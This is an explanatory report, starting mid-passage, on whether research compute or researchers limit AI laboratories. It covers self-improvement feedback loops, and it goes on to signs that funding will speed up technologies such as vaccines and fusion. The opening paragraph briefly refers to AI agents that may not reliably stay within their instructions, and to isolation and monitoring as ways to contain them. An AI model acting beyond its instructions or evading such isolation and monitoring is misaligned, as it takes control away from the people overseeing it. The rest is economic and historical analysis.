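Two weeks without any progress would leave the index about half a point lower than otherwise, too little to notice when the margin of error for a single model is several points. A pause of many months would matter more, especially because it would stop the reinforcement learning that seems to have caused the acceleration.

More money for training doesn't remove this limit and may tighten it by producing more capable agents sooner. A company can pay for stronger isolation and closer monitoring, which might be enough to let it resume work. But making a model that reliably stays within its instructions may need a method that nobody has found.

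## Whether compute or researchers limit AI laboratories

An AI company can run short of researchers or of the chips they need for experiments, and what extra money would achieve depends on which is scarcer. If chips are scarcer, the company should spend its next billion dollars on them, and a million AI systems able to do a researcher's job would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. If researchers are scarcer, those AI systems could speed up the work enormously.

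### From an idea to a better method

A researcher thinks of a change to a model's design or training, writes the code, and trains small models with and without the change. If the change helps, the team tries it on larger models, because a method that improves a small model can make a large one worse. The company then combines the changes that still help in its next big training run. People supply the ideas, the code and the judgement about which tests are worth running, and the tests run on research compute (computation used for experiments).

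Experiments use most of the computing in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

AI research depended heavily on equipment even before chatbots. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studied 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 for two computer-vision tasks. It estimated that a company doing this kind of research would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research.

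Suppose a laboratory with 10,000 researchers adds a million AI researchers of equal ability. It then has about a hundred times as much labour but the same research compute. The table shows the effect for different values of σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. All rows assume equal weights on labour and compute and a duplication penalty λ of 0.5.

| σ | Research effort multiplied by | A ten-year task takes |
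|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.1 years |
| 0 | 1 | 10 years |

Because compute and labour have equal weights, a hundredfold increase in compute with the same staff would have the same effect as a hundredfold increase in staff with the same compute. If labour had a weight of only a third, in line with the salary estimate, then at σ = 0.5 even unlimited AI researchers could raise effort by no more than half without more compute.

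### Two estimates from the same data

The top and bottom rows of the table use the two values of σ that Whitfill and Wu found. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of staff and compute changed as the prices changed. If companies keep their costs as low as they can, then

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

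where K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the cost of an employee and r is the price of compute. If compute became half as expensive relative to staff, a company would use six times as much compute per employee at σ = 2.58, and the same amount at σ = 0.

The first version of the model counts all research compute as one input and gives a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, companies can easily replace researchers with compute, or the reverse.

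The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. If a company buys ten times as much research compute, but its largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

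The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a full-size experiment. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to pay, so companies were probably using more compute in place of researchers, and σ comes out above 1. But a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to pay, because the largest models grew faster than compute became cheaper. If companies spent a growing share on experiments even as their relative price rose, they probably couldn't do without them, and σ comes out below 1.

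The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide their compute, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of full-size experiments, which is the input in the second version, never changes in their data. For a training run of a given size, the σ near zero then shows only that companies didn't cut their headcount when staff became more expensive relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

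Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that implies research used nine times as much compute as final training runs, although the two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio would not change σ if the true ratio stayed constant over the decade, but σ would change if the true ratio rose or fell.

The other figures are also rough. The headcounts include office and sales staff, and much of the pay data comes from job adverts and salary websites. The years listed for the four companies add up to 25 observations, but the results table reports 27. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, their σ estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 has very different consequences in their model.

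They find reasons to prefer each version. The first has better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of the training run should have left σ unchanged, and instead σ fell from 2.58 to about zero.

### When progress would sustain itself

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know σ because it affects whether progress could become self-sustaining once AI can do everything a human researcher does. Better methods would let the same chips run more copies of the AI, so the number of AI researchers would grow in proportion to A, the quality of the methods, even if the company bought no more chips and hired nobody. Progress would be self-sustaining if this made A grow faster and faster.

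If σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to A. The idea production function dA/dt = θ · A^φ · S^λ then becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(φ+λ), and the growth rate of A rises over time if φ + λ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort, so adding AI researchers soon stops helping. The growth rate then keeps rising only if φ alone is above 1. The table gives the value φ must exceed in each case, assuming equal weights on compute and labour.

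| σ | Condition | With λ = 0.5 | With λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + λ/2 > 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 1 | 1 |

Computer chips had a φ of about 0.8 when λ was 1. If AI research resembled chip research, fully automated research would sustain itself at a σ of 1 or more and slow down at any lower value. Whitfill and Wu think a φ above 1 is implausible, because progress would then keep accelerating even with a constant number of human researchers.

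Rapid progress is not necessarily self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how much a gain in AI ability speeds up later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. In the simplest version of the model, more compute or money speeds up progress without changing which effect is stronger.

Burtsev also shows that the time needed to build each new model limits how quickly a gain can grow. If each development cycle takes six months and multiplies the gain by 1.5, the gain grows at most 2.25-fold a year, however fast the research goes in between. Forethought, a research organisation, likewise names months-long training runs and a fixed supply of compute for experiments as the two major obstacles to self-sustaining acceleration, and expects them to slow progress.

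### The slow company and the automated one

Because the data are so poor, some researchers have turned to thought experiments. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour. Each company's total equals what ten million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would provide in a year, though it may be spread over a shorter or longer time.

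| Company | Staff | Time | Quality of staff | Chips per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | Nobody above today's median | 625,000 |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | Like a future leading laboratory | 2,500 |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class | 1 |

AutomatedCorp stands for a laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one.

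Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is about 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would progress far more slowly than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp would gain little, has to explain why today's laboratories happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

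One explanation is that companies choose that point. A farmer with the right amount of water for a field would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth of the water, but gain little from a hundred times as much. The constant-elasticity function shows the same pattern. Suppose that SlowCorp has 1/250 as much labour as NormalCorp, counting both staff and time, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much. With equal weights, and ignoring duplication and differences in talent, their research effort compares as follows.

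| σ | SlowCorp's effort | AutomatedCorp's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 times less than NormalCorp's | 650 times more |
| 1 | 16 times less | 50 times more |
| 0.5 | 125 times less | 2 times more |

The two steps are symmetrical only when σ is 1, so the thought experiment partly assumes its conclusion. Someone who believes σ is 0.5 can consistently expect SlowCorp to progress much more slowly and AutomatedCorp to gain little.

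Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the balance between staff and compute is so delicate. The compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and researchers have made good use of it throughout. They also ask readers to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have weaker researchers but similar computers. Human laboratories would look to those aliens as AutomatedCorp looks to us. Unless there is a specific reason to think that returns to labour run out at the human level, people should expect about as much from moving to AutomatedCorp as the aliens would from moving to human laboratories.

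The history since 2012 is weaker evidence than it seems. The largest models grew along with the supply of compute, so researchers may never have been able to run many more full-size experiments. They also had years to adapt to the extra compute. If SlowCorp existed, it would waste most of its 625,000 chips per researcher, because its methods and software were designed for a very different ratio of chips to researchers.

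AutomatedCorp has the opposite problem, because each of its researchers has just one chip. The usual reply is that clever researchers with plenty of time would find experiments that need less compute. Better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that, by the time such a company exists, it might train a model about as capable as GPT-4 in a week on 100 chips.

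Small experiments can replace large ones only if they predict what happens in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over an older design grew with scale, so a small test would have understated it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning would probably have failed on a model as weak as those of 2019, and no number of experiments at that scale would have revealed its value. A company could avoid this problem by settling for a final model small enough that it could run many experiments at full size, trading some scale for faster progress on methods. Nobody has tested how well this would work.

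### Multiplying the links in a loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They treat AI research as a loop in which better methods produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort and so leads to still better methods. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop, and if the result is above 1, progress speeds up without any extra staff or compute.

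They estimate two of the links from existing data:

- Methods improved about threefold a year while research effort also grew about threefold, so 1 per cent more effort eventually gives about 1 per cent better methods.
- A 2.7-fold improvement in methods adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The remaining unknown is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. Each point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the product to exceed 1.

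One test of whether the loop sustains itself compares two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported in a company survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so the product is about 0.56, below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself. The staff would have needed to become about 12 times as productive for the product to reach 1.

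The 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Staff are also only one part of research effort. If they account for a third of it and compute for the rest, a fourfold gain in their productivity multiplies effort by only 1.6, and the product falls to about 0.19.

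A loop below 1 can still make other funding more effective. At 0.56, a 1 per cent increase in effort from outside leads to another 0.56 per cent through the loop, then 0.31 per cent, and so on. Methods would eventually improve about 2.3 times as much as without the loop.

The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that its Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. The estimates of the other two links are also uncertain, because they come from different years and assume that better methods help equally at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that better methods help mostly at large scale, the loop would weaken in a company whose compute had stopped growing.

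Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the loop could speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no compute, training would still use half as much as before. They expect AI to help most with work that a computer can check easily, such as making existing software run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

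### More capable or cheaper to run

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI's contribution to research into capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, which is the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

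In Tadepalli's model, the gain from AI labour depends heavily on the share of research tasks that still need humans. With the central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited AI labour that could do half the tasks would multiply research output by at most about six. If it could do 90 per cent of them, the maximum would be about 370 times. A million AI researchers that could write code but not choose what to investigate would therefore achieve much less than a million that could do both.

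The condition for each kind of improvement is that it must outpace research effort:

- Efficiency improved by roughly 2.5 times a year, while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4 times a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.
- Capability has a ratio of 3.45, well above the threshold. Tadepalli estimated it from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. On these figures, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work each time that length doubles.

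Both ratios are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli says the data is too weak to treat this figure as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The more informative results are that efficiency was the lower ratio in 80 per cent of cases, and that learning its true rate of improvement would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

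The model leaves out the compute used for experiments. It can show whether AI labour could replace human labour, but not whether a company would have enough chips to test the resulting ideas. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ near zero were right, progress could stall even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held.

### Staff, chips and pay

AI companies have added staff about as fast as any research field has grown. The staff of AI laboratories, including people who do no research, has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to figures cited by Tadepalli. The world's stock of AI chips has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year, so compute per employee has probably risen. But the compute used to train a notable model has grown about fourfold a year, so the number of full-size experiments per employee has probably fallen.

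AI laboratories have competed fiercely for well-known researchers. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, but if the offers were close to that size, Meta thought a few people were worth as much as thousands of chips. It probably would not pay so much if ordinary engineers with more compute could do the same work.

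High pay mostly moves top researchers between companies. Greenblatt and Lifland add that a laboratory can't pay its staff to think faster, and can hardly hire much better researchers than it already has. This helps explain why AI systems that can do research would be so valuable to these companies. If an AI matched a laboratory's best scientist, the laboratory could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

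Those chips come out of the same budget as experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI systems that write code for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. Even so, a company that keeps adding AI workers will eventually have to run fewer experiments unless it buys more chips.

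### Eight times as much code

AI-written code gives some evidence about which input is scarce now. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues report this figure alongside the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff claimed. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled is much lower than either, and is the only one of the three from outside the company.

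A simple calculation shows how an eightfold gain can shrink to a twofold one. Suppose that writing code used to take a fraction f of the time needed for each advance, that AI makes this part eight times as fast, and that nothing else changes. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/8)

This equals 2 when f is 0.57. On these assumptions, the other 43 per cent of the work takes 86 per cent of the time, and even instant coding would raise the speed only from 2 to about 2.3 times the original.

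The real gain in coding is probably smaller than eightfold, because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work and AI systems may write longer programs than people would. In that case, coding took up more of the original time than the calculation implies, and speeding it up further would help more. The twofold figure is METR's judgement, and it may include the effect of having more chips and staff.

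The remaining work probably consists of deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and checking the results. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Better AI systems could help if ideas and judgement are now the main constraint, but if experiments are, companies need more chips or a way to learn more from each experiment.

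The output figures that companies publish can't show which of these explanations is right. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have laboratories give randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra compute and compare the results. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

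## Signs that tell the two kinds of limit apart in advance

AI laboratories can find out what limits them by giving some teams more staff or chips, but a government usually has to decide whether to fund a new vaccine before anyone has such results. The verdicts on the atomic bomb, cancer research and the other cases came after the outcomes were known, whereas a sponsor needs signs that are visible at the start.

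### Vaccination and reading lessons

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, a science-policy researcher at Arizona State University, and Richard Nelson, the economist who had argued for parallel projects in the 1950s, proposed three rules in the journal *Nature*. The rules describe when research money is likely to solve a social problem quickly. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, gives their wording, which in plainer terms is:

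- The technology itself contains most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.
- People can judge its effects by clear criteria that few of them dispute.
- A standard technical core already exists, and the research improves it.

Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccinating children with teaching them to read, both of which researchers have studied at length. A vaccine acts mostly inside the body, so it protects a child in a badly run clinic almost as well as in a good one. Vaccination succeeds in the United States despite what Sarewitz and Nelson called "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system", according to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Doctors, schools and insurers can agree that vaccination works, and researchers have had a vaccine to improve for more than two centuries.

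The success of a reading method depends heavily on the teacher, the pupil and the school. No method has stayed dominant for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century. Many reading researchers would call this too pessimistic, because controlled studies favour teaching the links between letters and sounds. But thousands of teachers still have to put that finding into practice.

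When a problem fails the rules, Sarewitz thinks sponsors should describe the research as a long-term search for basic knowledge, with a significant chance of failure. That is good advice for a field held back by missing ideas. But a problem can also fail the rules because a known solution is hard to carry out, in which case the field may not be missing an idea.

Sarewitz and Nelson applied their rules to climate change and favoured research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Since then solar power has become far cheaper, while air capture remains tiny and expensive. Their advice made sense for the whole energy system, which people can change only by replacing power stations, vehicles and factories. But the rules would have given a different answer for the solar panel on its own, because it had a standard core and manufacturers could easily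 measure its cost and output.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that a technology can advance without meeting the rules and can meet them without advancing. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no theory to guide him and no standard core to improve. They suggest using the rules to screen out unpromising routes. Experts rate a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and the ratings combine into a score:

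F = [g(p₁) · g(p₂) · g(p₃)]^(1/3), where g(p) = 3p² − 2p³

The formula multiplies the three parts, so a zero on any rule makes the score zero. With 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high, synthetic dyes in the nineteenth century score 0.90 and natural dyes 0.18. This is weak support for the method, since the economists already knew which dyes had won.

The economists also scored ways of storing electricity on a large scale, then an unsolved problem. Batteries scored 0.50, pumping water uphill 0.36, flywheels and compressed air 0.18 each, and superconducting magnets 0.10. They concluded that none was promising enough to ensure a solution, and they thought batteries of the necessary size were physically unfeasible. Power companies in California and China have since installed enough batteries to move large amounts of solar power into the evening. Batteries improved partly because companies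 wanted them for phones and cars, and the economists did not consider that demand in their scoring. They may still be right about storing electricity for weeks.

### Close and distant products

In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) separate products by how much research remains. They call a vaccine technologically close when it has reached late-stage trials, and distant when researchers still have to work out how to make one. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to add to the price that poor countries pay for a vaccine if it meets a technical standard.

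In 2007, donors pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. One vaccine already protected against the strains common in rich countries, and others for poorer countries were in late-stage trials. When a product is this close to ready, the main task is persuading companies to build enough factories. Three vaccines qualified, and they have reached more than 150 million children. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than it did for a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the programme, accept that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

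When a product is far from ready, researchers usually know much more than the sponsor about whether the idea will work. A promise to buy the product then has an advantage over a grant, because the sponsor pays little if nothing arrives. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) found in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the best design for such a promise depends heavily on how far development has come. But a company that sees no workable route has little reason to invest, however large the promised payment.

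A product's stage of development can be misleading. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so a vaccine may be one trial away from approval but very unlikely to pass it.

### Signs from earlier funding surges

The earlier cases suggest four more signs.

A working example, or a theory that experts accept, is evidence that a goal is possible, though it may be little help in reaching it. The Sun shows that fusion is possible, but engineers can't copy it. Insisting on a theory can also be a mistake, because people sometimes find a method that works before they understand it. Nelson's slides, *The uneven evolution of human know-how*, list vaccines after Pasteur and Koch among the effective technologies with a shallow scientific base.

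A more useful sign is a measured result that improves regularly with something money can buy, as chess ratings did with computing speed. A sponsor can extend the trend and check the forecast at the next step. This sign can mislead when the measured result isn't the goal. For example, drug companies tested compounds ever more cheaply while the number of new drugs per dollar fell.

Sponsors can also raise a small budget first and see whether results improve. This test works badly when a goal has a threshold, since half of a critical mass does not produce a smaller explosion. The test can also make a field look too promising because the first extra money goes to good proposals that were already waiting, as at the NIH.

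The last sign is whether forecast dates hold. A simple measure is the slip rate:

s = (new forecast date − old forecast date) / (years between the two forecasts)

The slip rate, s, is the number of years a goal's forecast date moves later for each year that passes. At s = 0 the work is on schedule, and at s = 1 the goal stays equally far away. If s remains constant, a goal forecast to be R years away will take R/(1 − s) years, so a five-year forecast becomes ten years at s = 0.5.

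Between 1976 and 2021, the American target for a first fusion plant moved from 1990 to between 2035 and 2040, slipping at least one year for every year that passed. But the 1990 date assumed a budget that the government never provided, so the slippage is poor evidence of a missing idea. A date can also slip because the first forecast was too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted a computer chess champion within ten years. It took forty, although the basic method was sound.

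### The signs when each surge began

The table applies the signs to the earlier cases. "Direct fix" means the product would solve the sponsor's problem without many other changes. "Quick test" is stricter than the rule about agreed criteria, because the test must also be fast enough to guide the next attempt. A question mark means an informed person could reasonably disagree, and a dash means there were too few forecasts to judge. Chips and Go had no surge, so their rows describe 1971, when the chip data begin, and 2000, when the Go prize expired. The table omits the doubling of the NIH budget because it had no single goal.

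| Goal and date | Direct fix | Quick test | Technical core | Example or theory | Regular trend | Small sums help | Dates hold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | yes | yes | no | yes | no? | yes? | – | 1945 |
| Cancer cure, 1971 | no | no | no? | no? | no | yes? | – | not yet |
| Better chips, 1971 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | kept pace |
| Chess champion, 1989 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no? | 1997 |
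| Go champion, 2000 | yes | yes | no | yes? | no | no? | – | 2016, with new methods |
| Drugs by mass screening, 1990 | no? | no | yes | yes | no | no? | – | fewer per dollar until about 2010 |
| Open Erdős problems, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no? | yes | – | 17 of 68 by late October |
| Driverless taxis, 2015 | yes | no? | yes? | yes? | no? | yes | – | some cities |
| Fusion power station, 2021 | yes | no? | yes? | yes | yes? | yes? | no | not yet |
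| Higher AI test scores, 2020 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Human-level AI, 2020 | no? | no? | yes? | yes? | yes? | yes? | no | not yet? |

Someone applying the rules strictly would have rejected the atomic bomb project, because in the summer of 1942 nobody yet had a working reactor or separation plant to improve. But an accepted theory made up for the lack of working equipment. In drug screening, by contrast, companies had an excellent technical core and plenty of existing drugs to learn from, but their laboratory tests poorly predicted what would help patients.

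Go had a perfect test, but its programmers lacked a method that improved much with faster computers. Human champions were a working example, but they couldn't put how they judged a position into a form that a programmer could use. The two rows for AI have the same date and largely the same spending, but their signs differ because their goals are different.

The most informative single sign that more funding will speed up a technology seems to be a quick way to test whether it works. Money worked best where a sponsor had such a test and either an accepted theory or a method with a record of success. Driverless taxis fit this pattern less well, because companies could not test safety quickly, yet the money still produced a service after a long delay.

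### COVID-19 and HIV vaccines

Vaccines against COVID-19 and HIV are a somewhat fairer test, because neither case helped to suggest the signs.

In 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. *Operation Warp Speed*, a report by GAO, the government's audit office, describes more than $10 billion in funding for six vaccine candidates and a goal of 300 million doses, with the first due in January 2021. A vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer, according to HSToday, but regulators authorised two COVID-19 vaccines by the end of 2020.

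The government paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped the phases of their trials. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that the programme reduced its risk by choosing vaccines that stimulate the immune system in different ways, much as the leaders of the bomb project had backed several methods. But all six candidates shared one risk because they targeted the spike protein on the virus's surface.

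HIV vaccine researchers have also had a lot of money. Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, puts research spending at almost $1 billion a year, so about ten years at that rate would match Operation Warp Speed's early commitments. In the mid-1980s the US health secretary said a vaccine would be ready in two years, but there is still no effective one.

| Sign | COVID-19 in spring 2020 | HIV in the mid-1980s |
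|---|---|---|
| Direct fix | yes | yes |
| Quick test | yes, because infections were common and symptoms appeared within days | no, because new infections were rarer and AIDS took years to appear |
| Technical core | yes, several ways to make vaccines | yes?, but the usual ways were too dangerous |
| Example or theory | yes, because most patients cleared the virus | no, because patients did not clear it |
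| Regular trend | no? | no |
| Small sums help | yes? | no? |
| Dates hold | – | no record yet |

The trial of the COVID-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech produced its result less than four months after it began. In the placebo group, 162 people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 8 in the vaccinated group, which was about the same size. The vaccine's efficacy was therefore 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent.

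An HIV vaccine trial that reported in 2009 was the largest up to then, with about 16,000 participants and a cost of $119 million. Over about three and a half years, 74 people in the placebo group and 51 in the vaccinated group became infected, an efficacy of 31 per cent. Yaqub describes the effect as limited and transient. An earlier vaccine based on a surface protein had failed completely. Researchers stopped the trial of another vaccine in 2007 when more vaccinated people than placebo recipients were becoming infected. Later large trials, which ended in 2020, 2021 and 2023, also failed.

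Most people who catch COVID-19 clear the virus, so vaccine designers can study their immune response and try to reproduce it. The immune system doesn't normally clear HIV, so designers have no such response to imitate. HIV also mutates so fast that six years after infection, the virus in one person can vary as much as influenza does worldwide during an outbreak. A vaccine might have to stop the infection within hours, before the virus changes enough to escape.

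The standard vaccine methods were also risky. A weakened live virus might mutate back into a dangerous form, and a killed-virus vaccine might contain some live virus. Most designers therefore used only parts of the virus, which can't cause AIDS but give the immune system less to recognise. Animal tests were little help, because chimpanzees can catch HIV but don't normally develop AIDS, and results from related viruses in monkeys may not apply to people.

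A sponsor could have seen some of this early. Yaqub quotes an American health official who warned in 1986 that testing an AIDS vaccine would not be easy. But scientists had plenty of ideas for vaccines at the time, and only learned how poorly those ideas suited the virus after studying it more closely. The signs would have justified doubt about the two-year forecast, but not a confident prediction of forty years without a vaccine.

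Operation Warp Speed also did not have to pay for the basic ideas. The two vaccines that regulators authorised in 2020 use messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make the spike protein. Scientists discovered mRNA in 1961, and a French team made the first mRNA vaccines in 1993, according to *How Did We Get Here*. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* reports that researchers had spent decades developing the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells. BioNTech and Moderna had each spent about ten years on expensive research without a product on the market, according to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*.

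The programme's money therefore paid for the last stage. Moderna received nearly $1 billion in research aid and an order for 100 million doses worth up to $1.5 billion, according to *Rethinking Innovation in Drugs*. Pfizer did not take the programme's research money, but the US government ordered 100 million doses from it for $1.95 billion in July 2020, as *Monoclonal antibodies for COVID-19 therapy and SARS-CoV-2 detection* records. mRNA alone does not explain the success of COVID-19 vaccines, since Chinese companies made useful ones from killed virus, an old method, and mRNA has not yet produced an effective HIV vaccine.

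Funding for HIV research also produced useful results. The NIH centre that helped design Moderna's Covid vaccine was set up to develop an AIDS vaccine. HIV drugs also improved quickly, partly because doctors could test them on very ill patients willing to accept severe side effects. In 2025 American regulators approved a preventive drug, injected twice a year, that stopped nearly all infections in its trials. More drug research made it possible to prevent HIV, but a vaccine still seems to need a new idea.

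### Sorting 34 diseases

In a broader test, Yaqub sorted 34 diseases by whether researchers can safely learn from infections in people and whether they have good animal models. Ten diseases, including AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, met neither condition. Three of those ten now have vaccines that protect only partly, and the other seven have no vaccine of their own. Of the remaining 24 diseases, 21 have a vaccine. Doctors can treat the other three, syphilis, chlamydia and a group of streptococcal infections, with antibiotics, so demand for a vaccine has been weaker.

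Years before the pandemic, Yaqub had also named SARS, which is caused by a close relative of the COVID-19 virus, as a disease for which vaccine development responded quickly to demand. That counts in favour of his method. But he sorted most of the diseases after their vaccines existed, and a successful vaccine can make an animal model look better than it did beforehand.

### Few cases, and famous ones

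The table of signs has the same weakness in a stronger form, because anyone filling it in now knows the results. It also has only 11 cases, so a sign could match the results by luck. If each result were simply a success or a failure, a column filled in by tossing a coin would match at least nine of them about 3 per cent of the time. With seven such columns, the chance that at least one would match that well is about 21 per cent. Looking for the best combination of signs, such as a quick test combined with an accepted theory, makes a lucky match more likely still.

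The cases are also famous, mostly because the money achieved something spectacular or because people expected it to. Programmes that brought a modest result forward by a year or two rarely become examples, so the table probably makes the two kinds of limit look more distinct than they usually are. Sponsors could collect better evidence by recording the signs for every large programme at the start and checking the results later.

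An accurate reading of the signs can go out of date. Polio, diphtheria and yellow fever were once in Yaqub's difficult group, but researchers developed new techniques and better animal models, and vaccines followed for all three. For example, researchers found that they could infect monkeys, which do not normally catch polio, by injecting the virus into the brain. A sponsor who judged polio hopeless before that discovery might have been right at the time, but would have needed to look again soon afterwards.
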